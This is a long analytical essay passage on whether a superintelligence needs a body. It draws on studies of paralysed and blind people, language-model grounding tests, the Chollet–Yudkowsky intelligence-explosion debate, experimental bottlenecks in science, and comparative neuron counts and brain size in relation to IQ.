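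Most intelligence tests require a child to speak, draw or move blocks. The clinic used Raven's matrices, in which the child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. The examiner pointed to each option in turn and the child signalled "yes" to choose one, with an eyebrow or eye movement if necessary. The median IQ was 120, and no child scored below 100. Thirteen of the children also took a test of grammar comprehension, matching spoken sentences to pictures, and their median score was exactly average for their age. How well a child could move was almost unrelated to IQ (a correlation of 0.015) but strongly predicted how well the child could speak.

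The figure of 120 does not show that paralysis makes children more intelligent, because Zappa and colleagues had no comparison group and left out children who couldn't signal yes and no reliably or who had epilepsy or breathing failure. Raven's matrices also measure only one kind of reasoning. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with the disease who had cognitive problems. The children in Zappa's study had also not been motionless from birth. Their parents or doctors first noticed signs at 4.4 months on average, and 15 of the 22 later drove a powered wheelchair.

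The choice of disease affects what these studies can show. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* reports that most children with cerebral palsy who cannot speak learn to understand words more slowly than other children. But cerebral palsy comes from damage to the developing brain, so this finding doesn't show how much of the delay is due to lack of movement. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, whose muscles fail but whose brains are mostly spared, show little of this delay.

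The Milan results make it hard to argue that a child must crawl, walk and handle things freely to reason about patterns or understand grammar. These children had sight, hearing, touch and hunger, so the results don't show what happens when a child grows up without them.

The same limit applies to all three groups. A human mind might need some senses or limbs even if it needs no particular one, just as someone who can get home by bus or by train can do without either one but not without both. No study has tested a person who never had any senses or limbs, and even Chalmers doubts that such a person would develop the ability to think.

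### What language models miss about words

Language models can take some of the same tests as people. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on six senses (the usual five plus awareness of the inside of the body) and on movements of five body parts. Researchers can give a model the same instructions and compare its ratings with theirs.

Xu and colleagues compared models with people in this way in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Models came close to people on properties that don't involve the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word is. They were furthest from people on sensory and motor properties, as a defender of embodiment would predict. But the gap could exist either because text doesn't contain the information or because the models picked it up and failed to use it.

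Wang, Isola and Cheung's *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found signs of the second. They gave Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text, captions without the pictures they described, and asked it either to continue the caption or to imagine seeing the scene. They then compared which captions the model treated as similar with which pictures a separate model, trained only on images, treated as similar.

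Across 1,024 picture captions, asking the model to "see" brought its groupings closer to those of the image model. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without the instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the captions it treated as most similar included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest captions were other plates of food. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the match with the image model, so visual vocabulary alone does not explain the improvement. Similarly, on 975 captions of sound recordings, asking the model to "hear" brought its groupings closer to those of a model trained on sound. The practical benefit was small. On 2,334 questions about pictures that the model knew only through captions, the score rose from 64.8 to 67.1.

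Training can narrow the gap much further. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, extra training on people's sensory and motor ratings of words. They then measured how much each pair of words differed in these ratings, and compared the model's ranking of the differences with people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation in English to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also got better at rating movements, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

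But a version given extra training on questions and answers hardly improved at giving ratings. A person who understood how something feels could presumably use that knowledge in either format. The model trained on ratings may have learned how to do a rating task more than it learned about sensation. Those ratings also came from people with bodies.

Adding senses to a language model doesn't automatically improve its grounding. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared two older OpenAI models on 3,611 words. GPT-4o was no better grounded than GPT-4, even though only GPT-4o could process sound and video as well as text and images.

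The newest of these studies complicates the idea that models are weak mainly on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", brings to mind. They sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and mere word associations. Compared with people, the models gave too many word associations and too few inner states. They gave about as many sensory answers as people did, but for different words. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.38 with people's, compared with about 0.97 expected between two groups of people. Larger models did not do reliably better.

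When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate nouns directly on qualities such as colour or emotion, the best model's correlation with people's ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. So current models can produce much of what people associate with a word, but they don't do so unprompted the way people do.

This may not be a defect. If one person thinks of a childhood grievance on hearing "justice" and another thinks of "law", neither has misunderstood the word. These studies all measure how closely a model resembles people, but a superintelligence could be very unlike people, so tests of performance matter more.

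### A proof about needles

In 1917 the Japanese mathematician Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle needs to turn all the way round. There is no smallest area, because with enough back-and-forth movements the needle can turn within a region as small as you like. Mathematicians went on to ask about any set of points that contains a needle of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can even have zero area, or zero volume in three dimensions. According to the Kakeya conjecture, it must still be large in another sense.

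That sense is dimension. Suppose we cover a set with small boxes of side *ε*. If the number of boxes needed grows roughly like (1/*ε*)^*d* as the boxes shrink, the set has dimension *d*. A line has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2. The conjecture is that a set in *n*-dimensional space with a needle in every direction always has dimension *n*, as a solid does. Human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

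In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved a harder statement, the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. It concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The company published the result that month with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026).

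This is much better evidence of ability than a fluent conversation. The models could not have copied the answer, because nobody had it. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap in it, so the verdict doesn't depend on a generous reader, as it might in a Turing test. The problem is about space, and having a body may help with real needles on a table, but no mathematician has physical experience of turning one in seven dimensions.

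The proof refutes the claim that the highest-level intellectual work always requires a body of one's own, but not more modest claims. Mathematics is the subject that would best suit even Chalmers's imaginary thinker without senses, so someone who thinks that bodies matter for understanding kitchens or patients can still accept the proof. The proof also doesn't show that text alone is enough, since leading models now learn from images too.

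### Questions that people find easy

A month later, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. They assembled it starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

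That percentage depends partly on how many of the questions involved pictures and on which earlier failures went into the exam. A more telling finding is that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning longer from that misreading won't help much.

So the same kind of system can prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove and still misread a picture that most people would find easy. This makes it difficult to treat perception as a necessary foundation for all higher reasoning. The models can do advanced reasoning despite unreliable perception, and the blind adults and paralysed children reason well although they lack much of the perception or movement that other people have.

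The exam does not show whether a body would fix this weakness. The models already had the pictures, so they did not fail for lack of visual input. Moving around might teach a system things that still images leave out, such as what the back of an object looks like or which of two overlapping things is nearer, but better training on images and video might teach the same things. Either way, a system that still makes such mistakes falls short of Bostrom's definition.

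### Borrowed experience

A defender of embodiment can reply that these models still depended on bodies, because they learned from text written by people who had them. On this view, the needle proof relied on centuries of mathematics by people who had drawn figures and moved objects, and the models used their results.

There is good evidence that text carries information about bodily experience. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of Mandarin words from 378 speakers and tried to predict the sensory and motor ratings using only information about how the words occur in language. The predictions of simple statistical models had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. Blind people also learn about sight through other people's language.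 Bedny and colleagues point out that a blind person lives among a sighted majority and hears verbs like "glance" about as often as anyone else.

I think the reply is correct about where the models' knowledge came from, but it gives up most of the original claim.

This reply weakens the claim that an intelligent system needs a body to the claim that somebody in the system's past needed one. A superintelligence could meet that condition by reading. The reply also doesn't fit some of the strongest Go programs, which learned by playing against themselves and took nothing from people except the rules and the design of the program.

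The comparison between blind people and models also has limits. Trott warns against treating them as equivalent and points to an essay in which Emily Bender criticises the analogy at length. Kim and colleagues argued in 2021 that people turn what they hear into theories about causes, while the text-processing programs of the time only tracked which words go together. Later models have made that contrast less sharp, but another difference remains. Kelly had a sense of touch to compare with sight, whereas a model trained only on text has no senses to draw on. Studies of blindness therefore show that other people's words can fill in for one missing sense, but only studies of models can show whether words can fill in for all of them.

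Knowledge learned from other people also includes only what they thought worth saying or writing down. The blind participants who didn't know that bears are larger than cows had spent their lives among people who could have told them. A model that relies on human text will have similar gaps, though they may be rarer because it is trained on so much text. Training it on more text cannot fill the gaps where nobody has yet made the observation.

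## Can a mind keep getting smarter without physical experiments?

When no text contains an answer, an AI system could still try to work it out by thinking, and it could try to improve its own thinking first. Some people expect this kind of self-improvement to lead to an intelligence explosion. As the philosopher David Thorstad describes the idea, AI systems gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, the improvement accelerates, and they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who built them. If all this could happen inside a computer, a system could become superintelligent without a body and perhaps without much contact with the world.

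François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, argued against this in a 2017 essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

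### The brain in a jar

Chollet thought that every intelligence is specialised for being a particular kind of creature, such as an octopus or a human. He thought that believers in an intelligence explosion instead picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without limit, whatever its surroundings. In his view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more goods to come out, because a mind's senses, movements and surroundings would have to develop along with it.

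His most general argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. For example, if a coin is flipped three times and all eight possible sequences are equally likely, then after two heads, HHH and HHT are still equally likely, so no method of guessing the third flip does better than chance. The same would be true after a thousand heads in a row. Chollet concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

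Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here, because in our world a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will very probably land heads again. Where there are regularities, some learning rules work in more situations than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most other coins. Laplace's rule of succession, by contrast, starts without favouring either side. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the probability of heads on the next flip at

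(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, while people can also spot patterns in the order of the flips.

| What produces the flips | Fixed 73% rule | Laplace's rule | A person looking for patterns |
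|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Right from the start | Near 73% after a couple of hundred flips | Much like Laplace's rule |
| A coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Always wrong | Near 7% after enough flips | Much like Laplace's rule |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated forever | Always wrong | Settles on 1/3 for every flip | Nearly certain of every flip |
| A fair coin | Always wrong | Settles near 50% | Does no better than chance |

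The methods become more general from left to right, although none can beat chance on the fair coin. Yudkowsky puts an ideal method called Solomonoff induction further along this scale. It could learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but no real computer could run it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more dismissive of Chollet's use of the theorem, which he called trivial, though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

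The theorem does require every learner to assume some kind of regularity. But the assumption that nature will follow the same laws tomorrow has little to do with having two hands, and it held even for people on the Moon, where no human ancestor had lived.

### Octopus bodies and children raised in the wild

Chollet also asked what would happen if someone put a newborn human brain into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days. He wrote that human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks, and eyes on a moving head.

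Yudkowsky answers with the coin example again. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed 73% rule and be unable to learn. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after it has seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That rule also starts at 73%, but a thousand flips of a 7% coin would lower its estimate to about 13%, and more flips would bring it closer to 7%. He doesn't claim to know which comparison is right, and he thinks it hardly matters, because people also have slower, more deliberate ways of learning, which let them fly aeroplanes. Given a console and an octopus-shaped robot, they could practise moving the arms or write a program that learns to do it. He doesn't think it would matter if an AI system took three days to get used to an octopus's body.

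This seems right, but the thought experiment suggests only that evolution prepared newborn brains for one kind of body. It doesn't show how well an adult could adapt to another kind, or how well a machine could, which evolution never prepared for anything.

As evidence that surroundings matter, Chollet cited feral children, who grow up without human company and, he wrote, can no longer acquire language when they return to society. Yudkowsky compares this with eyesight. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light in childhood, but only because light was always present as the brain evolved. Children have likewise almost always grown up among people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop alone. Yudkowsky adds that engineers can build things that evolution never did, such as wheels.

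The cases are poor evidence for either side because nobody can separate the effects of missing human culture from those of hunger, fear or a disability the child already had. An article in the Literary Review of Canada recounts that cruelty or accident created these children's circumstances, that many of them died young or suffered further neglect, and that the scientists who studied them recorded their disappointment.

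Yudkowsky's favourite case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. After three days it played far better than any human. He sees no strong reason why a later system couldn't surpass people's understanding of scientific investigation in the same way.

There is at least one reason to doubt that a mind can keep getting smarter without physical experiments. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go, so it could play millions of games inside a computer and learn who won each one as accurately as on a real board. But nobody knows all the rules that govern a liver cell, so a program trained on a simulation of one would get better at predicting the simulation, including its mistakes.

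### How much of Chollet's argument survives

Yudkowsky agrees that a learner with a general method needs some experience before it becomes good at a particular problem. He objects to Chollet's inference that the learner therefore needs so much experience that it slows everything down, since the amount might be three days or three decades.

Chollet was also right that when one part of a system improves, the other parts can hold it back. Yudkowsky's own numbers illustrate this. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster than ours, and who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might then progress 50 times faster, well short of 1,000. Suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for things that thought cannot hurry, and the thinking in the rest of the time becomes *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up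 by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

If *k* is 1,000, a factor of 50 means that waiting took up only about 2% of the original time. If waiting took up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking would just double the project's speed. The formula leaves out the important possibility that cleverer researchers would find quicker experiments or need fewer of them.

Other parts of the essay have fared worse. Chollet argued that people with very high IQs don't achieve correspondingly exceptional things, so a superhuman brain wouldn't either. But all human brains are nearly the same size and design, and Yudkowsky points out that studying the cleverest chimpanzees wouldn't show whether humans could reach the Moon. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals changed history. But Chollet thought science was advancing only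 at a steady rate, whereas Barak thinks it has been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make others. He thinks simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate it further.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, raised the problem of missing data nine years before Chollet's essay. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he coined "thinkism" for the belief that people or machines can solve any problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, with not much happening the next day. It could not work out how cells age by reading every paper, he writes, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still learn nothing new about particles without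 a collider. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which grow no faster than before.

Kelly was attacking a story in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make protein fragments, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. This AI has no body, but it needs laboratories and a courier as well as thought. The story is least believable in assuming that everything works the first time.

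Protein folding has since become a good test of Kelly's view. The AI system AlphaFold predicts protein shapes so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and it has spared biologists many measurements. But it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, so it shows what computation can do once the data exist.

Kelly has largely kept to his position. Kelly (2017) made several claims that he thought were better supported than the usual case for a superhuman AI takeover, including that intelligence is only one factor in progress. In September 2026 he repeated another theme of the 2008 essay, that people recognise a singularity only in retrospect. According to Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Kelly gave language as an example.

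Most recently, in *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) traces scientific progress to new tools. The microscope led to the germ theory of disease, and the telescope helped people discover the laws of physics. He now expects AI to become a similar tool for studying minds, because researchers can open up, disturb and modify an artificial mind in ways they never could with a person's.

This weakens the case against an intelligence explosion, whether or not Kelly would agree. Experiments on artificial minds produce new data, but they run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to divide, so a system that investigates how to make AI smarter can do much of its experimental work inside the data centre. The shortage of physical data mainly limits a system's ability to learn new facts about cells or particles, rather than its ability to become better at reasoning.

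### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, takes a position between Kelly's and that of people who expect the world to change overnight. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He borrows a way of thinking from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may similarly gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five things it might be short of or run up against:

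- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Nobody can forecast a chaotic system far ahead, and a far more powerful AI could do so only slightly better.
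- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials slow things down even when the technology works.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

A mind has reason to want better access to the physical world only when slow experiments or missing data limit it. Chaos and the speed of light would limit it just as much if it had a body.

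Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He argues that more and better researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because laboratories would still have to build equipment and repeat experiments, learning something each time.

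Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments take time, but they disagree about how much can still be discovered from existing knowledge. CRISPR supports Amodei's view, though less strongly than it seems to in hindsight, because the scientific literature of the 1980s also contained many hints that led nowhere. It took laboratory work to tell which ones were good.

Amodei has since spoken mostly about when such AI will arrive, but an earlier arrival would not make cells grow faster. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* reports that in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he was 90% confident of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. It also argues that faster discovery depends on institutions as well.

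### A theorem, a program and a drug

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. It forecasts the most acceleration in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development.

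| Task | Feedback needed | How fast it comes | Does more thinking shorten the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether each step follows from earlier ones | Often seconds or minutes, with a proof checker | Yes, since nearly all the work is thinking |
| Improving a program | What the program does when it runs | Under a second for a small test, weeks or months for training a large AI model | Partly, by making fewer or smaller tests necessary |
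| Showing that a drug is safe over five years | What happens to people who take it, compared with similar people who don't | Five years after the last participant starts | Hardly at all for the five-year result |

OpenAI's models could prove the local smoothing conjecture without new facts about the physical world because mathematics doesn't require any. Even an excellent programmer can't always predict how a large program will behave, and sometimes has to run it to find out. This takes longest when the program is a large AI model that needs months of training. Yudkowsky expects his sped-up researchers to get round this delay partly by choosing less ambitious experiments that finish sooner.

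The drug is different because researchers need to measure how its effects develop over time. Following 5,000 people for one year yields as many person-years of data as following 1,000 people for five, but the shorter study cannot detect a harm that begins in the fourth year. Detecting rare harms also requires many people. If a drug injures one person in 10,000, researchers must give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

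Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks roughly two months would have been enough. He expects that powerful AI could cut the whole process to roughly a year per drug. Patients could then get good drugs much sooner, but nobody would yet know their effects after five years.

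More intelligence would still help in other ways. A superintelligence might choose better drugs to test, so that fewer five-year trials failed. It might also search decades of medical records for early signs of late damage, such as a change in the blood that appears within weeks. Amodei thinks reliable signs of this kind may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing. An early sign might convince doctors that they didn't need to wait if the new drug worked much like older ones. But if it worked in a way that no drug had before, they would have to wait to find out whether the sign still predicted harm.

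### Access to a laboratory

The AI that Amodei describes has no body of its own, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, order materials, and tell human researchers which experiments to run, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. In a fully automated laboratory, a program would choose an experiment, machines would carry it out, and the program would use the result to choose the next one.

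Such a laboratory could work through the night and run many experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for them to finish. Suppose a problem requires 1,000 experiments, each with cells that take three days to grow. Done one after another, they would take more than eight years. If they don't depend on one another, a laboratory with enough equipment could finish them all in three days. But if the work needs 20 rounds, each designed from the results of the last, it takes at least 60 days no matter how many robots there are. A smarter AI might need only five rounds, or 15 days, but the cells in each round would still take three days to grow.

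Measuring the benefit in practice requires care. A widely shared paper by an MIT PhD student, which The Argument describes as a notorious fraud, reported that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. Even a genuine result would have concerned AI that assists human scientists, which does less than AI that runs a laboratory.

Kelly wrote in 2008 that useful AI systems must be "embodied in the world", but his examples are colliders, prototypes and experiments on cells, which all call for instruments rather than a body. Human scientists also rely on instruments. They can't feel a proton or see a protein, so they learn about both from numbers on a screen. An AI system could read the same numbers. It needs a body only in the earlier sense of an interface, one that connects it to physical things as well as files.

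A mind that studies the physical world still needs technicians or separate machines to do work such as filling test tubes and repairing colliders. A robot body of its own might make the laboratory work easier, but it would not shorten a drug trial.

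## Do more neurons make an animal or a person more intelligent?

Slow experiments limit a mind, and a biological mind may also be limited by its number of nerve cells. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the best anatomical predictor of an animal's mental abilities is its number of cortical neurons, the nerve cells in the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which is the part most closely tied to reasoning. If the same were true of people, making a biological mind much more intelligent would require enlarging the brain, so cognitive enhancement would have to begin with the body.

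### Which animal comes first?

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2025) gives brain masses and cortical neuron counts for many mammals. The total for the elephant comes from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), and the totals for people and chimpanzees come from *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022). The birds' neuron counts come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Němec and colleagues, 2016). Birds have no layered cortex like ours, so their figures in the last column are for the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex.

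| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Pilot whale (a large dolphin) | about 2,800 g | no agreed figure | 3 billion or 37 billion (disputed) |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
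| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

An elephant's brain is three times the size of a person's and has three times as many neurons, but only about a third as many in the cortex. Nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have speculated that the elephant needs so many there to control its trunk.

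A large body might need a large brain just to run it, so biologists have long compared the two. The usual measure is the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass of a typical mammal of its size. In the psychologist Harry Jerison's version, with both masses in grams,

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

A 70 kg person has a quotient of about 7. A 6.8-tonne minke whale has a quotient of about 0.6, even though its brain is nearly twice as heavy as ours. The measure ranks people far above whales, as most of us would expect, but it does worse with other animals. In *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) point out that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas, although gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

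Brain mass misleads because the brains of different animals pack their neurons differently. In most mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, while in primates the spacing changes much less. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use these rules to estimate the number of cortical neurons *N* from a brain mass of *M* grams:

- for primates, *N* ≈ 27 million × *M*^0.93
- for whales and hoofed mammals, *N* ≈ 25 million × *M*^0.60

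Doubling brain mass therefore gives a primate about 1.9 times as many cortical neurons, but a whale or giraffe only about 1.5 times as many. These rules are rough, and the primate rule predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a human, about 50% more than the actual count. Birds pack their neurons even more tightly than primates do. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain is less than a quarter as heavy.

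People rank first on only one measure in the table, the number of cortical neurons, and only if the lower figure for the pilot whale is right. Preferring that measure because it puts people first would be circular, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite some independent support for it, from work in which the number of these neurons correlates with cognitive ability among primates and among birds. Comparisons between very different animals support the measure less. Magielse and colleagues note that crows and their relatives seem capable of causal reasoning and something like mental time travel, yet a raven has about a fifth as many of these neurons as a chimpanzee.

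### Do dolphins have more cortical neurons than people?

*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which is most of the cortex. That is more than in any other mammal studied up to then, including humans. Yet *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) describes the human total of 16 billion cortical neurons as the highest on record for a mammal. If pilot whales do have more than twice as many cortical neurons as people, the number of neurons alone cannot explain why people do physics and pilot whales don't.

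The disagreement comes from two ways of counting. Mortensen and colleagues used stereology, in which researchers cut the brain into thin slices, count the neurons inside small frames on some of the slices, and scale the count up to the whole cortex. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the other method, the isotropic fractionator, in 2005. Researchers grind the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count them in small samples. An antibody that sticks to neurons' nuclei shows what share of the total came from neurons.

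The clearest disagreement is over the minke whale. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that it has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut the cortex from the right half of one animal's brain into 148 blocks, processed each separately, and estimated 3.2 billion for both halves together. A rule based on other non-primate mammals predicted 3.4 billion.

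They blame the higher figure on sparse sampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the gap, because the random error on a count of 215 is only about 7% and the estimates differ by a factor of four. Frames that happened to land on crowded patches wouldn't explain it either. A total of 12.8 billion implies an average of about 11,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the most crowded block that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found had 4,510.

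They also argue that their method must have worked because the two teams roughly agree on the number of other cells. That agreement can't settle the matter, because missed neurons would barely change the number. If the antibody had failed to mark 9.6 billion neurons, the team would have counted them among the 133 billion other cells in the cortex, making that total only about 7% too high. Comparisons on tissue from other species, where the method matched careful stereology, are better evidence that it works.

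The low count for the minke whale seems more likely to be right, because it fits the pattern in related animals. But the minke is a baleen whale, not a dolphin, and the estimate of 3 billion for the pilot whale is a prediction from brain mass. Until someone applies both methods to the same dolphin brain, nobody can be sure that people have more cortical neurons than every dolphin.

Even an agreed count would be hard to interpret, because neurons differ between species. Minke whale neurons have shorter branches and fewer points of contact than giraffe neurons. They also all contain a protein that may generate heat, so they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm. Szegedi and colleagues report that 60–80% of one fast-firing type of neuron have insulated fibres in people, compared with 25–40% in rodents, and the insulation makes signals travel faster.

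### Brain size and test scores in people

Scanners can measure the volume of a living person's brain, but they can't count its neurons. Studies of people have therefore mostly examined whether those with bigger brains score higher on intelligence tests.

In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 samples totalling 26,764 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between brain volume and IQ. Among the 23,403 healthy people, it was 0.24. They repeated the analysis under 432 combinations of reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the correlation was positive under every combination but never large.

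The correlation between brain size and intelligence has shrunk as the evidence has improved. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. Small studies produce extreme results by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the striking ones, so Pietschnig and colleagues regard even 0.24 as an upper limit. Poor intelligence tests, however, make the correlation look weaker than it is. In healthy samples, it was 0.31 with the best tests and 0.19 with merely good ones.

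In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) studied brain volume and reasoning in 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They fixed their analysis in advance to avoid selective publication, and allowed for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain volume and reasoning was 0.19, and brain volume accounted for about 2% of the differences in scores. The reasoning test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.25. People with an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, or about 2 IQ points.

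Comparing men and women shows that a difference in brain volume may matter little. Men in the study had much larger brains than women on average. If volume affected scores between the sexes as it does in the pooled samples, men would score about 4.5 IQ points higher. Nave and colleagues found only small differences in test scores, and suggest that other features of the brain, such as women's thicker cortex, may compensate.

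None of this shows that a larger brain causes a higher score, since a well-fed child in a good school might end up with both. Comparing siblings removes many such explanations, because they share parents and usually a home. Earlier sibling studies with fewer than 100 people found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used data on 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, and found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain size and score after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the correlation between head circumference and score was 0.19.

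These results make it likely that brain size has some effect of its own, though a sibling who was ill as a baby might have both a smaller brain and a lower score. Brain size and intelligence are also linked genetically. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* compares genetic data on brain volume from 47,316 people with data on intelligence from 269,867, and finds a genetic correlation of 0.24. Many of the shared genes help regulate cell growth, so the same gene could affect brain size and intelligence in separate ways.

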